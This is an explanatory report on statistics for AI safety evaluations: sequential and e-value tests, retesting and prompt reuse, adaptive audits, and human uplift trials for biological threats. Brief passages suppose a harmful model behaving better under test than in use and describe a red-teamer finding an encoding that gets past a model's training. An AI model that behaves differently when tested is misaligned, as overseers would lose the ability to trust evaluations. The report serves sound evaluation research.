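Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They report that when the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. The savings are similar in the running example for a model at the acceptable rate, at 37% with limits of 5% on both errors and 27% with limits of 1% and 10%.

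The number of trials saved depends on which fixed plan the developer would otherwise have used. Under Wald's test with 5% limits on both errors, a model that never produces a harmful output passes after 366 trials, 60% fewer than the 913 in the fixed plan with the same limits. But the fixed plan that allows no harmful outputs needs only 299 trials, because it sets no limit on false positives.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also assume independent trials. If prompts come in families and the testers run each family together, several harmful outputs from one unusual family can cause the test to flag an acceptable model, and a long run of near-identical harmless prompts can cause it to clear a harmful one. Mixing the order of the prompts helps with the second problem, but it does not make the trials independent.

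Sequential tests could save more money on AI agents because each trial costs more. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expects Wald's test to cut the number of runs by about half, and reports a 78% reduction in experiments. Those experiments looked for drops in how often agents succeed at tasks such as customer support. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes far fewer runs than distinguishing a harm rate of 0.2% from one of 1%. *AgentAssay* is also a technical report by one independent researcher, so others need to confirm the savings.

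Other methods stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, without testing two rates against each other. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the AI Security Institute that ends a test once the 97% interval for a model's score is less than five percentage points wide. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have made between 57% and 97% of the trials unnecessary, and the average score changed by only 0.6 points.

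An error of 0.6 points hardly matters when measuring general ability, but in a harm test it is a large part of the 0.8-point gap between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. An interval five points wide could easily contain both rates. With its standard settings, the tool also cannot estimate a rate below about 0.25% for any prompt, so it could not report the acceptable rate of 0.2% even with unlimited data.

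Pilditch added a safeguard against stopping before a rare event has occurred. It requires an interval five times as narrow when the estimated rate is very low. In a simulation in which successes made up 0.65% of the data, the tool stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation switched the safeguard on whenever the estimate was below 10%. The standard threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard.

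The intervals can be too narrow. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch says the tool guarantees the width of the interval rather than how often it contains the true value. The method also requires testers to shuffle the prompts, which the software it runs on does not do by default.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests a looser rule, which is to stop sampling a prompt once its estimated failure rate stabilizes, usually after 20 to 50 samples. But an estimate of zero stays at zero until the first failure. A prompt that produces harm 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing none in 50 samples, so a stable estimate is weak evidence that rare harms are absent.

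Some methods use bounds that are supposed to hold however often the tester looks. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling when such a bound puts a model's error rate clearly above or below a limit. After n samples, the distance from the observed rate to the bound is

√( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the tolerated chance of error. With δ at 5%, ruling out a 1% harm rate this way takes about 32,000 clean trials. The formula allows for the variability of an event that happens half the time, which is far greater than that of a rare harm. A developer therefore needs a bound designed for low rates as well as one that permits repeated looks.

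Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to shorten testing further by choosing which question to ask next. They use earlier models' results to predict how the new model will do on each question. Poor predictions make the test longer, but the bounds stay valid. In simulations with 500 questions, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the more sophisticated rules, and the methods took longer when the new model differed more from its predecessors. The study is preliminary, and the narrowest interval it targeted was five points wide, so it does not show how much the approach would shorten a test for a harm rate near 1%.

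### When another trial is worth its cost

Error limits do not account for the cost of trials. A developer who can put a price on both errors can instead keep testing while the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost of the extra trials.

Suppose L is 100, the prior probability of harm is 10%, and losses are in units of one false positive. Without any testing, the developer should withhold the model, for an expected loss of 0.9. The 775-trial test with a pass mark of two lowers this to 0.347, so it is worth running if the testing itself adds a loss of less than 0.553. The first hundred trials alone are worth nothing, because no result could change the decision. Even if all of them were clean, the odds of harm would be about 1 to 20, still too high for release. The developer therefore has to compare stopping with the best plan for continuing, since a developer who asked only whether the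 next trial, or the next hundred, is worth running would never start.

After 300 clean trials, releasing and withholding are almost equally good, with expected losses of 0.98 and 0.99. Another 300 trials would lower the expected loss by 0.67, to 0.32. If a false positive costs $10 million, that reduction is worth $6.7 million, or about $22,000 per trial. After 1,000 clean trials, the odds of harm are so low that it would take five harmful outputs in the next 300 to reverse the decision, so those 300 trials are worth only about $9 each. Automatically graded prompts may still be worth running, but many agent runs at Bhardwaj's $5 to $15 would not be.

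These values depend on the prior and assume that a harmful model does not behave better in tests than in use. If it might behave better in tests, the developer should spend the money on elicitation or a positive control instead.

Statisticians disagree about whether a developer who decides this way needs error limits at all. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that researchers should interpret data through the likelihood rather than through Neyman and Pearson's error rates. The likelihood ratio is the same whether or not the tester planned to stop at that point. Anscombe instead studied how to plan medical trials around the ethical duty not to keep giving patients an inferior treatment.

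The two views are compatible because they concern different error rates. Suppose the developer checks after every trial and releases the model as soon as the likelihood ratio falls to 0.09, which is the release threshold for L = 100 and a 10% prior. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are harmful, and about nine of these will reach that ratio at some point. All 900 acceptable models will reach it eventually. About 1% of the released models are therefore harmful, which is the level the release rule is meant to achieve. But the false negative rate is 9%, compared with 4.9% for a developer who looks only once, after 300 trials. If the true share of harmful models were 50% instead of 10%, about 8% of released models would be harmful. A regulator who does not trust the developer's prior therefore has good reason to require a limit on false negatives as well.

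### When the developer pays for the tests

The value of more testing also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose, as before, that L is 100 for society but 10 for the developer. After 300 clean trials, the next 300 are worth 0.67 to society but 0.034 to the developer, or $340,000 if a false positive costs $10 million. If the trials cost $1 million, society would benefit from running them, but the developer would rather release the model without them.

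A regulator can respond by refusing approval until the evidence is strong enough. The developer then has a different reason to stop if testing costs more than it expects to gain from approval. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses this situation for drugs. The developer pays for a series of trials and can give up after any of them. As soon as the combined evidence that the drug works passes a fixed threshold, the regulator approves it and refunds part of the cost of the trials.

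Measuring the evidence with e-values keeps the chance of approving an ineffective drug below 5%, however many times the developer tries. In drug testing this error is called a false positive, but it corresponds to clearing a harmful model, which is a false negative in pre-release testing. A developer who gives up early gets no approval, so giving up cannot increase the chance of this error.

The main example is an antibiotic that cures 65% of patients, when the standard for approval is 50%. The developer can run up to four trials of at most 200 patients, each costing $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. Approval is worth $240 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. If the first trial had 200 patients, 128 cures would be enough for approval. But the developer does not know the drug's true cure rate, and may give up after a disappointing trial even though society would gain from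 another.

In the simulations, the best refund was 10.8% of the developer's costs. It made the developer about 22% less likely to give up and raised the benefit to society by about 5.5%. Letting the developer test in stages raised the benefit by more than 35% compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, even when the single trial also had the best possible refund.

The result supports staged testing of AI models when the tests are expensive, such as long agent runs or expert campaigns. A developer could start with a small test and pay for more only if the early results were promising, while the regulator's limit on false negatives would hold throughout. A refund might help a small company that could not otherwise afford to test a useful model.

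The drug model leaves out the damage from a wrongful approval. Artola Velasco and colleagues count the same social benefit from every approved drug, whether or not it works, and rely on the 5% limit to keep out bad ones. Leaving out the damage may be tolerable for an ineffective antibiotic, but for an AI model with a loss ratio of 100 or more, the regulator would have to include it when setting both the refund and the limit. A refund that encourages developers to persist would also increase the number of harmful models that are approved.

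## Adaptive searches and repeated retesting

A preset test's error limits hold only if the developer runs the test once, on prompts chosen without looking at the results. Developers often patch a failing model and retest it until it passes, and red-teamers choose each prompt based on the last response. Both are good ways to find and fix problems, but the error limits calculated so far do not cover them.

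### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of clearing a model with a harm rate of 1%. If the developer repeats the test on the unchanged model, with new prompts each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

By the fourteenth attempt, the model is more likely than not to have passed. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. A team might test ten versions, each with a patch it believed in, but if none of the patches worked, it has given the same harmful model ten chances to pass by luck.

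Retesting after a patch that works is legitimate because the model has changed. But an outsider sees a failure followed by a pass whether or not the patch worked, so how far to trust the pass depends on how often patches work. Suppose 100 models with a harm rate of 1% fail the 775-trial test with a pass mark of three, and their developers patch and retest all of them. If half the patches lower the rate to 0.2% and the rest do nothing, about 46 repaired models pass, along with two or three unrepaired ones, so about 5% of the passes are wrong. If only one patch in ten works, about nine repaired models and four unrepaired ones pass, so nearly a third of the passes are wrong. A developer can make a pass more convincing by showing, on prompts outside the release test, that the patch lowered the harm rate.

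### Reusing the same prompts

Developers may reuse a test because new prompts are expensive. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, rerunning the test on an unchanged model gives it no extra chance to pass by luck. But if the developer patches the model between runs, the patches may fix only the failures that the test found. Suppose 1% of all possible prompts elicit harm, the 775-trial test includes eight of them, and the developer trains the model to refuse only those eight. The rerun finds no harmful responses and gives an upper confidence bound of 0.39%, but the harm rate in use is still almost 1%.

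Overfitting can happen even if the developer never sees the test cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a prediction model and learned only whether each had passed a test on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With a 10% error limit on each test and no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one bad change in 75% of simulations. By the end, the test results indicated that the model's AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) had risen by at least 0.02, but its true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was trying to overfit, repeating any kind of change that had passed, so an honest developer would probably do less damage.

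### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that allows a tester to stop at any time, for any reason. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains it as a bet. A bettor stakes one unit of money against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true, and the e-value is the amount the bettor ends up with. A bettor is unlikely to get rich in a fair game, so a large e-value is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

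Take the null hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 1%, and a bettor who thinks it is 0.2%. After each trial, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability of the result at 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%:

clean trial: 0.998 / 0.99 = 1.0081

harmful trial: 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2

A clean trial therefore adds 0.8% to the bettor's wealth, and a harmful one takes away 80%. If the harm rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2, which is 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the bettor loses on average.

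The bettor's running wealth is an e-process, the sequential version of an e-value. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large while the null hypothesis is true:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/b) ≤ b

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20, which happens with probability P. The expected wealth on quitting is then at least 20 × P. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) cites a theorem that no rule for when to quit can make a fair game favourable, so the expected wealth is at most 1 and P is at most 5%. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), this holds however the bettor decides when to stop, because the bettor can never go into debt.

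A developer who clears the model when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the false negative rate at or below 5%. This takes 373 clean trials in a row. The rule is almost the same as the clearing half of Wald's test, but the bettor may change the bet between trials as evidence comes in. A bolder bettor could bet that the harm rate is zero, and would lose everything on a single harmful output. Each clean trial would multiply the wealth by 1/0.99, so 299 clean trials in a row would be enough, as in the fixed plan that allows no harmful outputs.

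Under Ville's inequality, testers can choose when to stop but not which prompts to use. The game is fair only if every trial on a harmful model has at least a 1% chance of harm. Testers can ensure this by sampling prompts at random from an agreed set. A tester who switched to harmless questions would win money even if the model were dangerous.

### The price of stopping at any time

Patra and Jha point out that a procedure valid at every stopping time cannot be more powerful at a given sample size than the best test designed for that size. The table compares the bet on a harm rate of 0.2% with the fixed 913-trial test that allows four harmful outputs.

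| | Fixed test | Bet, clearing at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable models cleared within 913 trials | 96% | 83% |
| Trials needed for a 96% chance of clearing an acceptable model | 913 | About 1,380 |
| Average trials to clear an acceptable model | 913 | About 620 |
| Harmful models cleared within 913 trials | 5% | 4.1% |

The bettor usually finishes sooner, but with a budget of 913 trials would fail to clear more of the acceptable models. This is partly because the method also guards against errors after trial 913, in tests the developer will never run. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why the usual threshold of 1/b is stricter than necessary when testing has a fixed end. If testing could go on forever, the false negative rate would be just under 5%, which is consistent with the remark in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*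 (2022) that the inequality is "quite tight" in practice.

Other bets can be more wasteful. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with 100 looks at the data, an e-value procedure with a 5% limit wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in only 2.2% of studies. Confidence intervals also become wider. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for an interval for normally distributed data that is valid no matter when the tester stops. After 1,000 observations, it is about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary 95% interval. The paper also proves that every efficient method with this kind of guarantee relies, explicitly or implicitly, on processes like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, so developers can look for better bets but can't avoid betting without losing efficiency.

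### Auditing with an adaptive search

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues used such bets to obtain guarantees from a search in which the auditor decides during testing where to look and when to stop. The auditor looks for a failure mode, meaning a subgroup of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a threshold, such as 85% correct. The subgroup must make up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in the experiments).

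At each step, the auditor may use everything learned so far to choose any subgroup of that size, but must then draw a case from it at random. If the auditor writes new cases instead, the verdict applies to the mix of cases the auditor tends to write, which may differ from real use.

The auditor makes two bets, one of them against the null hypothesis that the model has no failure mode. Suppose the accuracy threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a correct one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Four wrong answers in a row multiply the wealth by more than 20. If accuracy is in fact 60%, a 20-fold gain takes about 20 cases on average. In more advanced versions, the auditor adjusts the bet as results arrive, or spreads the stake over several possible starting points so that cases spent searching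 reduce the wealth less.

The other bet is against the auditor's null hypothesis, which is that the search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can reject this hypothesis when it is false any more often than the test is allowed to reject it when it is true, because the search might still succeed. The auditor therefore starts this bet at case m, and the bet wins if the subgroups chosen from then on perform well.

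The system fails the audit if the first bet reaches 20 and passes if the second does. If neither does, the audit is inconclusive. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so limiting the chance of wrongly rejecting each one to 5% also limits the overall chance of a wrong rejection to 5%.

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark to simulate systems that were weak in chemistry. Accuracy on chemistry questions was 25–40% in the worst case and 60–77% in the mildest. They ran 100 audits in each condition, with at most 250 cases per audit and a budget (m) of 40. The adaptive auditor retrained a small model after every case to predict where the system would fail. It detected the weakness much more often than auditors that sampled evenly across known subgroups or used a separate initial sample to decide where to look. When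 the weak subgroup was specified in advance, an audit could finish in as few as 15 to 25 cases. No method produced a false positive when the system had no failure mode.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor started without this information but learned to sample the less accurate categories more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). An experiment with bird photographs and simulated errors gave similar results.

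For a release decision, the limit on the first bet caps false positives. The limit on the second caps false negatives only for systems whose failure mode this auditor's search would have settled on within the budget. In the GPQA experiment, the non-adaptive auditors often passed flawed systems. These passes broke no error limit, because the searches would never have settled on the weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust.

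An audit that fails to reject the model's null hypothesis has not shown that the model is free of failure modes, because the search may have been too short or too weak to find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that failing to reject would rule out failure modes if the search were certain to find any that existed and its budget grew without limit, but no real audit meets those conditions.

The small samples also depend on the 85% threshold, which could let the auditor pass a system after as few as 19 correct answers in a row once the second bet begins. If the threshold were a harm rate of 1%, passing would take at least 299 trials without harm. Very rare harms would still fall below that threshold. If one input in 10,000 elicits harm, a subgroup that contains all of those inputs and makes up 5% of the total has a harm rate of only 0.2%.

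### Finding a harm and estimating its rate

An adaptive search that finds a reproducible harm shows that the model can produce it. According to Kaur, if the procedure has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced finding is 20 times as likely from a model that can produce the harm as from one that cannot. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark result, which concerns how often the harm occurs rather than whether the model can produce it.

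The share of harmful outputs in an adaptive search is not an estimate of the harm rate in use. Suppose a red-teamer tries 300 prompts without success, then discovers that a certain encoding gets around the model's training. The red-teamer uses it in 200 more prompts, and half of them produce harmful outputs. The harmful share for the whole search is 100 of 500, or 20%. It would be the same whether users put the encoding in one prompt in a hundred or one in a million.

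Testers can concentrate on risky prompts and still estimate the overall rate of harm if they choose prompts at random with known probabilities. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) weights each result by the share of that type of prompt in real use, divided by the probability that the tester chose that type. Suppose fraud requests make up 1% of real use but half of a 1,000-prompt test. Each harmful response to a fraud request then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 20 fraud requests elicit harm and nothing else does, the estimated harm rate is 0.4/1,000, or 0.04%, compared with 2% without the weights. The probabilities can change during the test, provided the tester sets each one before drawing the prompt. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines selected test questions with e-processes, and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. This weighting isn't possible when a red-teamer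 chooses prompts by hunch, because the probabilities are unknown.

A search that finds nothing is informative only if testers have measured its detection rate on a positive control. That measurement may be out of date by the time of a retest, because the developer may have trained the model against the testers' techniques. In Kaur's example of a campaign with a 90% detection rate, a clean result had a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If such patches hide the harm from half of the campaigns that would have found it, the detection rate falls to 45% and the ratio rises to 0.61. The testers would need to measure the rate again on a harmful model with the same patches.

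### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on lucky passes | Effect on overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| New, unseen prompts for each attempt | None: still 40% in ten attempts | Prevents fitting to the old prompts |
| One error limit shared by all attempts | Keeps the total chance within the limit | Limits false passes if developers learn only "pass" or "fail" |
| A log of all attempts | Lets readers see how many chances the model had | Lets readers see which prompts the developer reused |
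| Independent testers | None if the developer can keep trying different testers | Reduces it if the testers keep the prompts secret |

The simplest way to share a 5% limit on false negatives among ten attempts is to allow 0.5% for each. In the 775-trial test, the pass mark would fall from three to one, and 46% of acceptable models would fail any given attempt. Keeping false positives to 5% as well would take about 1,560 trials per attempt, compared with 913 for a single test with a 5% limit on both errors.

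This division works even on reused prompts if the developer learns only whether the model passed and stops at the first pass. All earlier results are then failures, so the developer could have planned every patch in advance. A developer who continues after a pass, for example to release an improved version later, could receive many different sequences of results. Over ten attempts, these sequences could lead to 1,023 different tests, and dividing the error limit equally among them would make each test extremely strict.

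Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by recycling the error limit. When a version passes, its share of the limit goes to later versions. In a simulation with 15 tests on the same 800 cases, where most changes were improvements, an average of two changes were approved when the limit was divided equally and 4.5 when it was recycled. Allowing for the similarity between versions raised this to 5, or to 5.5 if the developer also specified an update plan in advance. Recycling does not help a developer whose model keeps failing, because only a pass frees up any of the limit.

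If the number of versions is unknown, the developer can give half the limit to the first version, a quarter to the second, and so on. With 775 trials per version, even a clean test is not enough from the seventh version on. The betting method works better because testing can continue for as long as necessary. The next table shows how many clean trials in a row each version needs, with new prompts each time.

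| Version | False negative limit | Wealth needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 459 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 545 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 631 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 20,480 | 1,234 |

Each new version of the model starts with a wealth of 1, but if the model has not changed, the developer should carry the old wealth forward. For example, eight harmful outputs in 775 trials reduce the wealth to 0.0012, and it would then take about 1,200 consecutive trials without a harmful output to reach 20. Outsiders can check whether the developer was entitled to reset the wealth to 1 if a log records every attempt and what changed in between.

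Kaur also recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling methods and decision criteria before testing, and that independent bodies hold the test prompts and control access to them. Independent testers have less reason than the developer to want the model to pass. But if one pass is enough, a harmful model tested by ten of them, each with a 5% false negative rate, has a 40% chance of passing at least once, the same as if its developer had tested it ten times. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to name the tester in advance and the tester to report every result.

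## Uplift trials with human participants

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, called arms, one with the model and one without it. Testers can run a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but each data point in an uplift trial requires a person. Few such trials have had enough participants to measure the difference between the arms well.

### Why the samples are small

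Suppose a share p₁ of people succeed at a task without the model and a share p₂ succeed with it. The number of participants needed in each arm is roughly

n = (z_a + z_b)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_a is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% limit on false positives, and z_b is 0.842 for a power of 80%. The null hypothesis is that the model gives no help, so a power of 80% leaves a 20% chance of a false negative.

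| Success without the model | Success with the model | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 53 |
| 12% | 27% | 84 |
| 4% | 16% | 75 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 251 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,824 |

Rare outcomes are the most expensive to study. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take more than 3,600 people in total.

Trials can also take up a great deal of each participant's time. In the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the 153 novices attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. Experts cost more per hour than novices. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts OpenAI's rate for experts at $100 an hour. Researchers must also pay for security, supervision and grading.

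Even with enough money, enlarging a trial about weapons is risky, because the trial can teach its participants something dangerous. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives this as one reason for stopping at 100 participants. OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the study, and every repeat would expose a new group of people to hazardous information. It accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. It also kept the tasks unrelated, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. A trial with 250 people per arm would expose 500 people, including the comparison group, who research the same questions online.

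Hong and colleagues reduced the hazard by substituting harmless tasks for dangerous ones. This makes a larger trial easier to justify, but researchers then have to argue that success on the harmless tasks predicts success on the dangerous ones.

Researchers also cannot recruit the people they are worried about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some organisations may use their own employees or people with security clearances instead. An AI company's staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, so the results may not apply to those attackers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly, inviting over 7,000 people to a trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000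 registered, but only 527 usable participants remained after vetting.

When a trial scores groups, its sample size is the number of groups, not the number of people. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, recruited 15 groups of three people to plan simulated attacks, according to Walsh. Each group produced one plan, so the sample size was 15. Even if RAND had divided the groups as evenly as possible, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. RAND found no significant difference between groups with and without a chatbot. An added group with experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the corresponding groups, and RAND concluded that who was in a group seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

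### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, had 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Every participant did five tasks, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

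On a 10-point scale, mean accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference after a Bonferroni correction. In a footnote, it added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

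The correction made a large difference to what the study could detect. With n people per arm, the smallest effect that a test has 80% power to detect is about

(z_a + z_b) · √(2/n)

standard deviations. For 25 people and a one-sided 5% limit, that is 0.7. OpenAI describes running a test for every metric, task and cohort, which makes 5 × 5 × 2, or 50 comparisons. Dividing the 5% limit by 50 leaves 0.1% for each, and the detectable effect rises to 1.1 standard deviations. (If OpenAI had corrected only for the ten accuracy comparisons, it would have been just under 1.) A real effect of 0.7 standard deviations on one task would go undetected 20% of the time without the correction and 73% of the time with it. Restoring the power to 80% would take about 63 people per arm.

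OpenAI recognised that this was the wrong way round for a safety test, writing that many statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk false negatives are potentially "much more costly than false positives". With the same 25 people per arm, OpenAI could have limited the chance of a false negative to 5% for an effect of 0.7 standard deviations by accepting a 20% chance of a false positive on each comparison.

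### Testing Marcus's critique

Journalists took the study as reassuring. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that it should worry readers more than it reassures them.

He mainly objects to the Bonferroni correction. He says researchers need it when they try many hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He is largely right. The correction would make sense if OpenAI had planned to flag GPT-4 because of any one of the 50 results, and even then it would protect against false positives, the less serious error.

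The uncorrected result would be more convincing if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure beforehand. Five metrics and two cohorts give ten possible totals, and if these were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if GPT-4 made no difference. But OpenAI does not seem to have searched for a significant result, since it left this one in a footnote. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 helped, though not of how much. If participants' average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the experts' gain would run from just above 0 to about 1.7 points. OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" holds only if 1.7 points is mild, and OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous.

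Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to tossing five tails in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 arm happened to get more skilled experts, it would tend to do better on every task. If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the GPT-4 arm leads on all five by luck is 1 in 6.

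Marcus's most striking figure is that experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed on one task. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, there would be a 17% chance of a gap at least this large in its favour (Fisher's exact test), and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus also chose this task from ten combinations of task and cohort. The figure depends on a cut-off too, and elsewhere in the same critique he objects to cut-offs because they discard information.

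The fourfold difference still matters. If the true rates were 16% and 4%, GPT-4 would have been a serious concern, and a trial with 25 people per arm would probably have missed it. Detecting such a difference with 80% power takes about 75 people per arm. Marcus called for roughly this kind of test, with more experts and a single preregistered hypothesis.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger, preregistered trial. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. One arm could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

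Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% without the models and 27% with them. At those rates, the trial would still have had about 75% power. At the internet arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73%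 to detect a tripling. An evaluator who cleared any model without a significant result would therefore have had a 64% chance of clearing one that doubled the odds.

A trial would need about 250 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 350 per arm to have a 90% chance. At the same attendance, the smaller trial would take about 74,000 participant hours. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to help predict the success rate, or longer trials so that more people might finish.

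The individual tasks gave some signs of a benefit. On one of them, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (p = 5.9%). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and having the models may have affected who stayed.

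After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that the language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. This is much more useful than "no significant difference", but it applies to models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still cites the trial as evidence about laboratory work, although developers had released several newer generations of models by then.

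### Learning more from each participant

If researchers cannot recruit more people, they can try to get more information from each one, most simply by using graded scores instead of counting successes. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and 4% of people without the model exceed the cut-off. If access to the model raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations, that share would rise to 16%. Detecting this shift takes 22 people per arm if researchers compare the scores, and 75 if they only count how many people exceed the cut-off.

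Hong and colleagues used a similar approach and recorded how far each participant got. For 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, more people completed the step in the model arm than in the control arm. These results are related, because participants had to complete the earlier steps in a task to reach the later ones. An analysis that accounted for this put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

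Graded scores can rise without any increase in danger. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, which may have earned them higher marks for completeness even if they had found no more information than the others. Partial progress may also be harmless if one difficult step always stops people. But ignoring partial progress can produce false negatives. Walsh points out that in OpenAI's study, someone who missed an early step but got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A model that helped with all the later steps could then appear useless.

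Researchers can also combine several tasks into one measure, as Marcus wanted. If scores on the five tasks correlate at 0.5, averaging them lowers the detectable effect with 25 people per arm from 0.7 single-task standard deviations to 0.54. Averaging also requires only one test, so it avoids the correction that raised OpenAI's figure to 1.1. But it can hide a large effect on one task. If a model raises scores by a full standard deviation on one task and does nothing for the other four, a test of the average has only 23% power, while testing the five tasks separately with a Bonferroni correction has about 89%. That difference would matter if the one task were the step where attackers usually fail. Researchers therefore need to decide which steps matter, and register the measure, before the trial.

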